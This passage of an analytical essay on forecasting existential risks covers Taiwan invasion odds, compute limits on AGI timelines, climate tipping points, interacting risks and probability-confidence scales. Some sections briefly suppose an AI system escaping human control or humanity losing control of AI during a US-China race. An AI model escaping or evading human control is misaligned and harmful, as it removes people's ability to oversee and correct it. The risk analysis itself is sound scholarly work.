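The forecasts differ partly because they cover different outcomes. Manifold's market follows the Metaculus definition of an invasion, which requires at least 1,000 Chinese military personnel on Taiwan with the aim of taking over the main island. An invasion that met this definition but failed would count, while a blockade that forced Taiwan to surrender might not. Even so, forecasts for much the same event range from 25% to 43%, and Sentinel's own forecasters ranged from 20% to 70%. All these figures predate the October assessment, which gives some reason to lower them.

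An invasion would not necessarily become a war between great powers, let alone a nuclear one. In *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger multiply a 37% chance of an invasion within ten years by a 50% chance that the United States intervenes and a 5% chance that the fighting then turns nuclear, which gives 0.9%. The last two figures are McGuire's guesses, but the calculation shows that a date for an invasion is very different from a date for an existential catastrophe.

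### The compute argument for 2030

For AI, the main argument for 2030 is about how long companies can keep increasing their inputs. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* points out that the compute available for training and running AI has been growing about threefold a year, and the number of researchers has also been growing quickly. Discoveries are most likely while these inputs are growing fastest. Growth can probably continue until at least 2028, but it would approach several limits soon afterwards.

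Money may be the easiest constraint to overcome. Companies are already spending the tens of billions of dollars needed to train a model in 2028 with 100 times GPT-4's compute. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions. Revenue from the leading AI models is now about $100 billion a year and has more than tripled annually. At that pace, it would reach $10 trillion around 2030.

Making enough chips is harder. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures all the leading AI chips, and AI already takes up about half of its most advanced capacity, so AI chip production can't grow much more by displacing phone chips. New factories need lithography machines, which print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If new chips also became 30% more efficient each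 year, compute would grow by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56).

Electricity and staff could also run short. AI chips may use 4% of American electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold increase would bring their share to 40%. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025, and the industry cannot keep hiring at that rate for long.

A slowdown matters so much because growth compounds. Suppose that AGI requires some multiple of the compute available at the end of 2026, and that software does not improve. In the second column of the table, compute keeps tripling every year. In the third, growth drops to 50% a year after 2028.

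| Compute needed, relative to 2026 | Date if compute keeps tripling | Date if growth slows after 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 2029 | 2029 |
| 100 times | 2031 | 2034 |
| 1,000 times | 2033 | 2040 |
| 10,000 times | 2035 | 2046 |

Each tenfold increase in compute takes about two years before the slowdown and nearly six after it. If AGI needs only ten times as much compute, the slowdown hardly affects the date, but if AGI needs 1,000 times as much, reaching that level takes until 2040.

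Better software does not remove the problem if researchers need compute to find it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks AI can complete, depends on compute. In their model:

growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here ε measures how strongly the time horizon responds to compute, λ how much running more experiments speeds up research, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The 1 in the bracket stands for compute used in training, and λ/β for compute used in experiments. The past ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth gives the value of everything in front of "growth of compute", so there is no need to measure ε, λ and β separately. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

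Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, while a simple extrapolation gave 2029. For 80% reliability, their estimate was seven years later than the extrapolation. The 2033 estimate already looks too late. By September 2026, the best models could complete tasks of more than 16 hours with 50% reliability. Even if the length of these tasks doubled only every seven months, as it did before 2024, it would reach a working month of about 167 hours around the autumn of 2028, before the projected slowdown has much effect. At 80% reliability, models could only complete tasks of about three hours, and the same rate would take them to a month in early 2030.

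The compute argument has two main weaknesses. The first is that nobody knows which row of the table is right. AI may become superhuman at well-defined tasks, such as coding and mathematics, but remain poor at long, messy work with no quick test of success. If coding takes up half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the engineer gets only 1.8 times as much done. AGI might then need far more compute than companies can build by 2030, or a new idea rather than more compute. 80,000 Hours considers this the best case against its view, but replies that AI has also been improving at longer, messier tasks.

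The other weakness is that growth might not slow on schedule. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it, and trillions of dollars in revenue could finance many new chip factories. AI might also take over enough research to speed up progress without much extra hardware, which Whitfill and colleagues assume will not happen. But a recession, strict regulation or a war over Taiwan could slow growth well before 2028.

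80,000 Hours puts the decisive period at 2028 to 2032. It gives a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives within the next few years, a 30% chance that it arrives later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else, and warns that these figures could easily move by 25 percentage points. If "the next few years" means 2027 to 2029, the chance of arrival in a given year, assuming it hasn't happened already, is about 16% in that period and 11% from 2030 to 2035. So even on its proponents' figures, the argument is a reason to expect the yearly chance to fall in the early 2030s, but it does not make 2030 a deadline.

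### Distance, speed and thresholds

All three claims try to estimate how long something will take to reach a threshold. If θ is the threshold, x the present level and r the speed at which x is rising, the time remaining is:

T = (θ − x) / r

The formula works well when people have chosen the threshold θ. Global warming is about 1.4°C and increasing by about 0.27°C a decade, so the world should reach 1.5°C in 0.1/0.27 decades, or about four years. This answer is reliable because diplomats set θ at 1.5°C, so it has no uncertainty.

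A natural threshold has to be estimated. In 2022 Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated the AMOC's threshold at 4°C of warming, with a range from 1.4 to 8°C. Global Tipping Points has since given a lower figure of about 2°C, and a 2025 study gave about 2.5°C. The table shows the date each estimate implies at the present rate of warming and at a slower one.

| AMOC threshold | Reached at 0.27°C a decade | Reached at 0.2°C a decade |
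| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4°C | Now | Now |
| 2°C | About 2048 | About 2056 |
| 2.5°C | About 2067 | About 2081 |
| 4°C | About 2122 | About 2156 |
| 8°C | About 2270 | About 2356 |

At the present rate of warming, the 2022 threshold range gives crossing dates from now to more than two centuries ahead. An error of 0.1°C in the threshold moves the date by almost four years. Scientists would have to know the threshold to within about 0.14°C to date the crossing to within five years, but the published range is 6.6°C wide. If governments stopped the warming at 2°C and the threshold were 4°C, the world would never cross it.

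The same calculation for coral reefs, whose threshold range is 1 to 1.5°C, gives a much narrower window, from about 15 years ago to four years from now. Scientists can therefore date a climate threshold in principle, but only if they know its temperature precisely and the world is warming steadily towards it.

War has no measurable threshold. Forecasters can count warships and landing craft, but no number of them makes an invasion happen. In June 2026, a small group on Metaculus gave a 41% chance of an invasion of Taiwan by 2035 if China does not disavow force, and a 10% chance if it does. A single announcement could make that much difference, so it makes more sense to forecast war as a probability per year than to estimate how far away a threshold is and how fast it is approaching.

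For AI, all three terms are in dispute. In the previous section's model of automated coding, forecasters disagreed about how much AI speeds up programmers today, how fast that speed-up is growing and how large it has to become. The compute table also assumes a value for the threshold, which nobody knows. If AI speeds up its own development, r rises with x, so dividing the remaining distance by today's speed gives a date that is too late.

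### How estimates become too precise

A calculation that gives a wide range can still reach the public as a single year, partly because people favor round numbers. The IPCC's paths have a milestone in 2030, the tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, and according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. People plan in decades, so the same year turning up in unrelated subjects is not evidence that the dangers are converging on it. The year 2027 has a similar appeal because it is the hundredth anniversary of China's army.

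People also drop the range when they repeat a forecast, as when "between 12 and 34 years" became "12 years". Quoting only the median hides the range too. A forecaster whose median for AGI is 2032 thinks it equally likely to come before or after that year, and might give 2032 itself less than a one in ten chance.

Headlines often also drop the conditions attached to a forecast. The IPCC assumed in its range that warming would continue at the same rate, and the AI Futures Project assumes in its dates that nobody deliberately slows AI development. These assumptions are useful for working out what will happen if people do nothing, but a prediction also has to account for what people will do.

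Warnings can change the outcome. General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, helped to prepare Davidson's 2021 testimony, and his command has since been moving troops, equipment and supplies into the region. If this deters an invasion, the warning will be part of the reason that 2027 is peaceful. But 2027 could also be peaceful because China never intended to attack. The two explanations can't be told apart from the outcome alone, so anyone who issues a false alarm can claim that the warning prevented the event. Forecasters can limit this problem by stating beforehand how likely they think the event is with and without a response.

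Finally, a date may refer to when a change becomes unavoidable or to when its damage becomes visible. Someone who heard that the AMOC would "collapse by 2065" might expect frozen harbours that year, decades before a full shutdown, and dismiss the idea when the harbours didn't freeze.

### When a date is defensible

A date can still be useful if it is not a prediction. *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026) reports that Clark, asked in October 2026 whether 2027 still mattered, said it did, as a deadline for preparedness and not a forecast of war. Armies need a date by which equipment should arrive and units should finish training, because without one each delay seems harmless. Such a date is reasonable if the danger is plausible by then and the preparations are worth their cost, even if war is unlikely that year. This may be why analysts expected preparations to continue almost unchanged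 after the intelligence agencies' softer assessment in March, as Local News 8's *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan* (2026) reports.

Planning dates also have drawbacks. *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) argues that the 2027 story has distorted priorities and caused needless panic. People easily miss Clark's distinction when they hear only the year.

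A target is also a policy choice, so governments can aim to cut emissions by 45% by 2030 without believing that a 44% cut would lead to disaster. The date lets voters check progress and discourages politicians from leaving all the work to their successors.

A forecast can be useful without naming a likely date. A forecast of at least a 10% chance of an event by 2030 may be enough to justify action, even if there is a 90% chance that the event doesn't happen by then. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on stocks of computer chips that would save the economy $50 billion if a war cut off supplies from Taiwan before 2030. The spending would pay for itself on average if the chance of such a war were above 2%. The forecasts for a Taiwan invasion or blockade by 2030 are all far above that, so the government would not have to decide which of them is right.

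80,000 Hours calls it clearly overconfident to put the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10%. The median expert and the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament both gave a lower chance than that, but AI has since advanced faster than either group expected. Even Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. People can therefore disagree by a decade about the most likely date and still agree that the chance this decade is above 10%.

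This reasoning works best for modest precautions that people can reverse. Closing every advanced AI laboratory would need a more careful estimate, because both the losses and the possible benefits are enormous. The probability also needs some support, since otherwise anyone could demand action by assigning a 10% chance to an invented disaster.

### Deadlines that pass

Climate deadlines have been passing for years. When the 12-year slogan appeared in 2018, the British journalist Ross Clark joked in *The Spectator* that the danger must be receding. In *Good news*, he recalled that the conservation group WWF had given the world five years in 2007, the International Energy Agency had given it another five in 2011, and by 2017 the figure was three. Asayama and colleagues predicted in 2019 that people may respond this way, and stop believing climate scientists, if a deadline passes and no disaster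 follows.

The joke depends on reading every deadline as a date for the end of the world. The three-year warning came from an essay in *Nature* by seven prominent climate figures. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) quotes their claim that if emissions kept rising or stayed level after 2020, the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable". Emissions did not begin a lasting decline, and the United Nations now expects the world to pass 1.5°C. The warning has proved fairly accurate for that goal, although the climate did not change abruptly in 2020.

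Deadlines can also encourage delay. In 2022 the IPCC reported that global emissions peak before 2025 on paths that limit warming to 1.5°C. Vote Climate One's *True grimness of IPCC's report still misunderstood* reproduces a BBC article which says that many news outlets took this to mean emissions could safely keep rising until then. Deadlines can instead lead to fatalism, where people who believe the last chance has gone see no reason to cut emissions further, even though every tenth of a degree still matters.

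There is little evidence about how large these effects are. Clark's column shows that critics cite missed deadlines, but not that this persuaded many readers who had previously trusted climate science. Critics of the 12-year slogan also have to consider its other results. Asayama and colleagues themselves connect it with the school strikes and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. A more accurate statement, such as "warming will probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052", might not have led many people to protest.

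A missed date can also make people too dismissive. OpenAI called 2025 the year of AI agents, and by December many people were mocking the phrase. In October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy had said that agents would take another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying newer agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The prediction was off by only a few months, and anyone who took the miss as proof that agents would not matter made a larger mistake.

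Waiting until a date is certain would often be worse. Direct measurements of the AMOC might have to continue for centuries before they gave a clear warning. Niklas Boers argues in *Not the day after tomorrow* that so much uncertainty calls for more caution than a precise date would, because the chance of tipping grows with every tenth of a degree of warming. His argument holds here because the uncertainty includes early dates. If it only added later dates, the case for acting quickly would be weaker.

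Precautions also take time. One that takes ten years has to begin ten years before the earliest date people want to guard against, and that date may be long before the median estimate. The IPCC's 2018 pathways took about 32 years to reach net zero. If the AMOC's threshold is 2°C, the world would reach it in about 22 years at the present rate of warming, so a government that waited for a confirmed date before starting a 32-year transition would be too late.

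## How do the three risks affect one another?

Suppose a war over Taiwan pushed the United States and China to rely on AI systems they had barely tested, and one of those systems later escaped human control. A table of separate risks would count this as an AI catastrophe, even though avoiding the war would have prevented it. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, an essay on interconnected dangers, objects that researchers usually treat existential risks as almost independent, which makes it seem sensible to ask which is biggest. If the risks interact, a funder who supports work only on the top-ranked risk may miss a cheaper way to reduce it.

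### Measuring a risk factor

Ord measures a risk factor, a condition that makes other dangers worse, by comparing the world as it is with an imaginary world that lacks it:

contribution = P(existential catastrophe as things stand) − P(existential catastrophe without the factor)

In a 2020 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord guessed that ruling out great-power war would remove about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century. His estimate of the total risk would then fall from 1 in 6, or 16.7%, to 15%. By that guess, war contributes about 1.7 percentage points, roughly seventeen times the 0.1% risk he assigns to nuclear war as a direct threat.

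The gap is so large because Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is so high. If ruling out great-power war lowered his 10% risk from AI by only a tenth, it would remove one percentage point of risk, ten times his figure for nuclear war. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction at 0.38% from AI and 0.074% from nuclear war. On their figures, a tenth of the AI risk is only 0.038 points. Even if ruling out great-power war also removed all of the nuclear risk, the total reduction would be 0.11 points, about one and a half times the nuclear figure. Great-power war would still account for more risk than nuclear war alone, since a nuclear war big enough to threaten humanity would almost certainly involve great powers, but the difference would be much smaller than on Ord's figures.

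Other estimates are as rough as Ord's. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at 0.05% to 2%. Stephen Clare considered several routes from great-power war to existential catastrophe and estimated a 1 to 2% chance by 2100. This supports Ord less than it seems to, because nearly all of Clare's figure comes from weapons that nobody has invented yet, and Clare left out the damage that international tension does to cooperation, which is a large part of Ord's reasoning.

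The three risks' contributions can't be added up if each is measured by how much the total risk would fall without it. For example, one percentage point of risk might come from a single chain of events in which failed harvests lead to a war, and the war leads to a reckless use of AI. Preventing any of the three would remove the whole point, so each would be counted as contributing one point, and the sum would be three points instead of one.

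*A Critique of The Precipice* praises Ord's mathematics for combining risks but doubts the expert judgements that go into it. It also asks how Ord would settle a dispute between someone who ranks AI first because its probability is highest and someone who ranks nuclear war first because it could happen sooner and would worsen other risks. Ord's measure partly answers this by putting direct and indirect effects on one scale. But it doesn't show how easy each risk is to reduce, and Ord warns that people could use the idea to justify whatever general good work they already wanted to do.

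### Rivalry and AI safety

Rivalry between states makes AI more dangerous if it pushes them to build powerful systems before they know how to control them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers of a race between the United States and China: one side might fall behind, the race might start a war, or humanity might lose control of AI. They argue that a race leaves less time for safety research and draws people and money away from it. A race also makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety, and the secrecy it encourages hinders public debate about the risks.

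All this assumes that safe systems take longer to build than unsafe ones. McAleese compares AI with nuclear fusion, which was used in hydrogen bombs in the 1950s but still does not power cities. In a 2016 mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and the first to finish wins. Either more teams or more hostility between them can raise the chance of disaster.

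The number of developers matters even without hostility between them, because the least cautious one may decide the outcome. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

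Some evidence suggests that politicians see AI development as a race. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and the Trump administration has cited the fear of losing ground to argue against regulation. It is less clear that China is racing to build superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could start one. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and point out that the United States itself had loosened its export controls to let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China.

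Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024, arguing that a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to work on safety, while one that is barely ahead cannot. This is a reasonable argument for having a lead but a weaker one for racing to get it, since the rival may speed up too and leave the gap unchanged. The leader would also have to know how far ahead it was and then slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present American government would slow down, and doubt that China would wait peacefully while its rival took a decisive lead.

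### AI and nuclear deterrence

AI could also make war more likely. Nuclear deterrence works as long as each side believes the other could strike back after an attack, which is why countries hide missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers. If AI could find these missiles by searching data from satellites and underwater sensors, a country might hope to destroy them all at once.

An AI breakthrough in detecting submarines could be dangerous because the same technique might work on a country's whole fleet. Suppose a country has ten submarines, each with a 90% chance of being found and sunk. If their fates are independent, the chance of losing all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so an attacker still has a 65% chance of facing retaliation. But if one detection method finds either every submarine or none, the chance of losing them all rises to 90%.

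The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attacks and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that unfounded fears can still be dangerous. A government that believes it is about to lose its deterrent has a reason to fire early in a crisis, whether or not the belief is true.

AI might also shorten the time leaders have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, or tempt a weaker state to hand that decision to a machine. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the "dead hand", for launching a retaliatory strike. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that people will stay in charge of such decisions, but others may not do the same. A country's AI capability is harder to measure than its missile stockpile, so two governments could each conclude that it was the stronger and go to war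 expecting to win.

A country might attack to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think this unlikely for now, partly because leaders tend to dismiss the technology as science fiction, and partly because bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed state would be extremely risky. They think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Leaders have risked nuclear war to avoid a strategic loss before, as in the Cuban missile crisis.

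AI could also reduce the risk of war, by helping inspectors check that countries are obeying an arms-control treaty or by correcting the misunderstandings that lead to it. Nobody has seen a crisis between nuclear powers with advanced AI on both sides, so the case for either effect is mostly theoretical. The harmful effects depend on fewer conditions, because one side's suspicion is enough to destabilise a crisis, whereas verification works only if rivals have first agreed on something to verify. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that none of this requires AGI, because a belief that AI will determine who dominates can already discourage cooperation and draw money into autonomous weapons.

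### Does climate change cause wars?

Researchers have measured the link between climate and conflict, but they can't yet do the same for AI and war. In a 2013 paper in *Science*, Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel combined the results of 60 studies. They found that when a place was hotter than usual, or its rainfall more extreme, by one standard deviation (a typical departure from the local average), conflict between groups was about 14% more frequent and violence between individuals about 4% more frequent.

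Halvard Buhaug and 25 other researchers disputed this the next year, objecting that many of the studies shared the same data, that the sample was unrepresentative, and that it made little sense to average such different kinds of violence. Hsiang and colleagues replied that the critics' own reanalysis contained errors. In 2019 Katharine Mach and others, including Burke and Buhaug, looked for common ground by questioning eleven experts at length. The experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries, and estimated its influence at 3 to 20% of the risk over the past century. They thought poverty and weak government mattered much more. They gave a 13% chance that 2°C of warming would substantially increase the risk of conflict, and a 26% chance for 4°C.

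These studies mainly cover civil wars and riots, so they are weak evidence about great powers. For a rough upper estimate, suppose the risk of great-power war is 0.5% a year and the 14% effect applies in full. Hsiang and colleagues expected most inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050. Warming of three standard deviations would raise the yearly risk by 42%, to 0.71%, and the risk over 75 years from 31% to 41%. If Ord's 1.7 points for great-power war grow in proportion to the 75-year risk, climate change adds about half a percentage point of existential risk by making war more likely.

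Ord guessed that climate change, as a risk factor, adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to existential risk, mostly because it strains cooperation between governments and takes up the time of people who might otherwise work on other dangers. He told 80,000 Hours that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk think its contribution is much larger, partly because they worry more about the collapse of civilisation.

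The interviewers also asked about climate change making pandemics worse. Ord found it hard to get a large number from such combinations. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, which would multiply a 1 in 10,000 risk from natural pandemics by ten. The added risk is 1/20 × 9/10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If ordinary climate stress instead raised a 10% risk from AI by a tenth, it would add one percentage point, more than 200 times as much, because the AI risk is so much larger to begin with. This comparison again relies on Ord's high estimate for AI.

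### What war does to cooperation

War would make it harder for countries to agree on limits to AI or on cuts in emissions. McAleese notes that a country suffering from war or severe climate change might be desperate enough to try risky new technology it would otherwise restrict.

However, enemies sometimes cooperate on safety. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each side was safer if the other kept control of its arsenal, and Rendall and colleagues think the same should be true of methods for controlling AI. This suggests that rivalry hinders the sharing of safety methods less than it hinders agreements that require a country to give up an advantage, such as a pause in AI development.

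War could slow AI development. Fighting around Taiwan might cut off the supply of advanced chips for years. That would give researchers more time, but the war would leave survivors less willing to trust one another. For such reasons, *Great power conflict*, an EA Forum essay that shares its title with the 80,000 Hours profile, says the long-run consequences of a war are hard to evaluate, even though extinction would clearly be bad.

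### How crises spread

Researchers who study linked crises often use the term "polycrisis". The best-developed account, a 2024 paper by Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues in *Global Sustainability*, describes three ways crises can become entangled. Several systems can suffer from the same underlying stress, one crisis can set off another, or two crises can keep making each other worse. The third would happen if an AI race increased the fear of war and that fear sped up the race.

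The economist Noah Smith had criticised the idea in 2022, arguing that economies and political systems have many mechanisms that push back against shocks, so problems can weaken one another as well as add up. High fuel prices caused by a war, for example, can encourage countries to build wind and solar power. Lawrence and colleagues' scheme is useful for spotting connections, but each connection still needs evidence about its direction and strength.

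In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a report for the United Nations and the International Science Council, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) used a survey of specialists to help narrow a list of 302 hazards to ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe. The ten included international armed conflict and nuclear winter. Climate change and AI were not on the original list, but Stauffer and colleagues singled them out as processes that could create or amplify other hazards. This supports treating both as risk factors, though such a survey can't show how much risk they add.

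### Combining the probabilities

Suppose three catastrophes have probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2% over the same period. The chance that at least one happens can't be less than 10%, the largest of the three. It would be exactly 10% if the two less likely events happened only in futures where the most likely one happened too. Nor can it be more than their sum, 17%, which would be right if no two ever happened together. If the events are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is the product of the chances of avoiding each:

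P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.02) = 16.2%

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against multiplying probabilities in this way without a reason to think the events are independent. The events it considers are the collapse of civilisation, permanent human disempowerment and extinction. But when the probabilities are small, assuming independence makes little difference to the total. It mainly affects the estimated chance that two disasters happen together.

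Take just the first two events, an AI catastrophe at 10% and a nuclear one at 5%, and suppose that intense rivalry between great powers makes both more likely. In one version of the future, such rivalry has a 20% chance of occurring. If it occurs, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 30% and of a nuclear one 17%. Otherwise they are 5% and 2%. The overall chances are still 10% and 5%, but the chance of both is now:

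0.2 × 0.30 × 0.17 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1.1%

The table compares this with other degrees of connection. In the third row, extreme rivalry has a 10% chance of occurring and raises the first risk from 5% to 55% and the second from 1% to 41%.

| Connection between the two | Chance of both | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| Moderate common cause | 1.1% | 13.9% |
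| Strong common cause | 2.3% | 12.7% |
| Nuclear catastrophe only alongside an AI one | 5% | 10% |

Between the first row and the third, the chance of both catastrophes rises more than fourfold, while the chance of at least one falls by about an eighth. The chance of at least one falls because the individual probabilities stay fixed, so when a common cause makes the two coincide more often, fewer futures contain either. If rivalry gets worse than forecasters expected, the individual probabilities rise, and so does the chance of at least one. Ord's 10% for AI already covers futures in which there is a war, so adding an extra amount for the effect of war would count that effect twice.

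The chance of two disasters happening together matters most when people could recover from either alone. Clare estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a second disaster would wipe out humanity after a great-power war, partly because natural catastrophes of that size are so rare. That reasoning works for an asteroid, which is no more likely after a war, but less well for an engineered disease or a badly controlled AI system that governments developed to win the war.

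### Would delaying AI make the world safer?

The order in which dangers arrive also matters. Delaying superintelligence would give researchers more time to make it safe, but would leave humanity exposed for longer to nuclear war and other risks that build up year by year. A safe superintelligence might reduce those risks, for example by inventing better clean energy or helping to enforce arms control.

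Using Ord's estimates, McAleese calculates that nuclear war, climate change and other state risks together add about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year. McAleese guesses that a year of safety research would lower the risk from AI by one percentage point, which is over 300 times as much. If these were the only considerations, people should be willing to wait centuries for AI.

A stronger reason to build AI sooner is that other new technologies may be dangerous too. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for other risks from future technology combine to about 8% over the century if the risks are independent, close to his 10% for AI. A safe superintelligence could help humanity through these other risks if it came first, but not if it came last. Building AI sooner also leaves less time to prepare for it, which could cancel the benefit. McAleese therefore favours slowing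 dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, though this would take much international cooperation.

McAleese mentions that war could make AI more dangerous but does not estimate by how much. Suppose the chance of a great-power war is 0.5% a year, and that such a war would raise the risk from AI by ten percentage points. Each year of delay in developing AI then adds 0.05 percentage points to that risk.

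| Effect of waiting one more year | Change in existential risk, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| State risks, including nuclear war and climate change | +0.003 |
| A great-power war that makes AI more dangerous | +0.05 |
| Other new technologies, spread evenly over the century | +0.08 |
| Another year of AI safety research | −1 |

The first three add up to about 0.13 points, so on these figures delay is worthwhile even if McAleese has overestimated the value of safety research sevenfold. But McAleese's one-point figure is a guess, and it assumes steady progress. If researchers solve the easy problems first, later years of delay will be worth less. A year of research may also be worth more when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones, which would favour a late pause in development over an early one.

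The calculation also treats the risk of nuclear war as roughly constant. But if deterrence is most likely to fail when one country seems about to build superintelligence, part of that risk comes from the arrival of AI, and delaying AI would postpone that part without increasing it.

Finally, the result depends on who waits. If only the more careful companies or countries stopped, less careful ones could overtake them, and the risk might rise. Even during a worldwide pause in AI development, chips would keep getting cheaper unless governments limited them too. More groups could afford to build a superintelligence once the pause ended, which McAleese thinks would make a race harder to control.

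## How should forecasters state their confidence?

Forecasters need to state both likelihood, which is how probable an outcome is, and confidence, which is how good the evidence for that probability is. A percentage alone gives only the likelihood. For example, scientists can check the 2022 tournament's estimate for natural hazards against a long record of eruptions and impacts, but its estimates for AI depend on arguments about systems that nobody has built yet.

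### Two scales

The IPCC gives its authors a separate vocabulary for each. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define seven likelihood terms, each with a range of probabilities. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how well it agrees. American intelligence agencies have a similar standard, known as ICD 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) lists its seven likelihood terms. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.)

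| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

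The same words mean different things on the two scales. A 15% risk is "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to an IPCC author. Other organisations have their own scales. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, NATO uses "likely" for 60 to 90% and the European Food Safety Authority uses it for 66 to 90%.

Both scales are too coarse for existential risks. On the IPCC's scale, the superforecasters' estimates for extinction from AI and from nuclear war are both "exceptionally unlikely", although one is five times the other. The intelligence scale doesn't go below 1%.

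Forecasters should state their confidence on a separate scale, because an estimate can stay the same while the evidence behind it grows. Four IPCC assessments between 1990 and 2013 gave the same likely range for climate sensitivity, 1.5 to 4.5°C, even though the research behind that range grew enormously over those years.

Forecasters can often gain confidence by claiming less. In 2013 the IPCC had high confidence that climate sensitivity was likely to fall between 1.5 and 4.5°C, which leaves at most about a one-in-three chance that it falls outside that range. From the same evidence, it had only medium confidence in a tighter limit, that a sensitivity above 6°C was very unlikely, meaning a chance of at most 10%.

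Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" for something nobody understands. A 50% forecast means that an event is as likely as heads on a fair coin, so a forecaster who has no idea how likely the event is should describe the evidence instead.

People confuse the two scales, so ODNI forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. A National Intelligence University research note (2024, but dating from 2019) found that the confusion persisted. The standard never defined the confidence levels, agencies used different criteria for them, and most intelligence products seemed to default to "moderate". The IPCC has had similar trouble. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes complaints that authors applied the IPCC's guidance inconsistently.

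The probability and confidence scales are also not fully independent. The National Intelligence University calls it nonsensical to judge an invasion almost certain but have low confidence in that judgement, because weak evidence cannot justify near-certainty. The same objection seems to apply to "1%, low confidence", since a 1% risk means 99% certainty that the event will not happen. The phrase makes sense if the forecaster means that further evidence could easily change the 1% to 0.1% or 5%, but not if it could just as easily change it to 50%.

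### When the same 1% calls for different decisions

Suppose a disaster would cost a country $80 billion, and the government could prevent the damage by spending $1 billion now. At a 1% risk, the expected loss is $0.8 billion, so on average the protection costs more than it saves. If the 1% estimate comes from a long and reliable record, the government can reasonably decide against the spending on that basis.

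Suppose instead that the 1% is the average of two theories that seem equally good, one implying a risk of 0.1% and the other 1.9%. A government that had to decide today on average cost alone would still decline the protection, but a study that showed which theory was right might change that decision. If the risk was 1.9%, the expected loss would be $1.52 billion and the protection would save $0.52 billion on average. There is a 50% chance that the study would find this, so it is worth up to $260 million. In the high-confidence case, the study would be worth almost nothing, because no plausible result would change the decision.

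Confidence in an estimate of yearly risk also affects the total risk over many years. A known risk of 1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of the event happening at least once in a century. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average is still 1%, but the chance over a century is 10% at the lower rate and 85% at the higher, which averages 47%. Each year without the event would also be evidence for the lower rate.

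Some people would pay extra to guard against the worse theory being true, even if they could not do the study. Whether to do so depends on how cautious they want to be as well as on the probabilities.

### How readers understand the words

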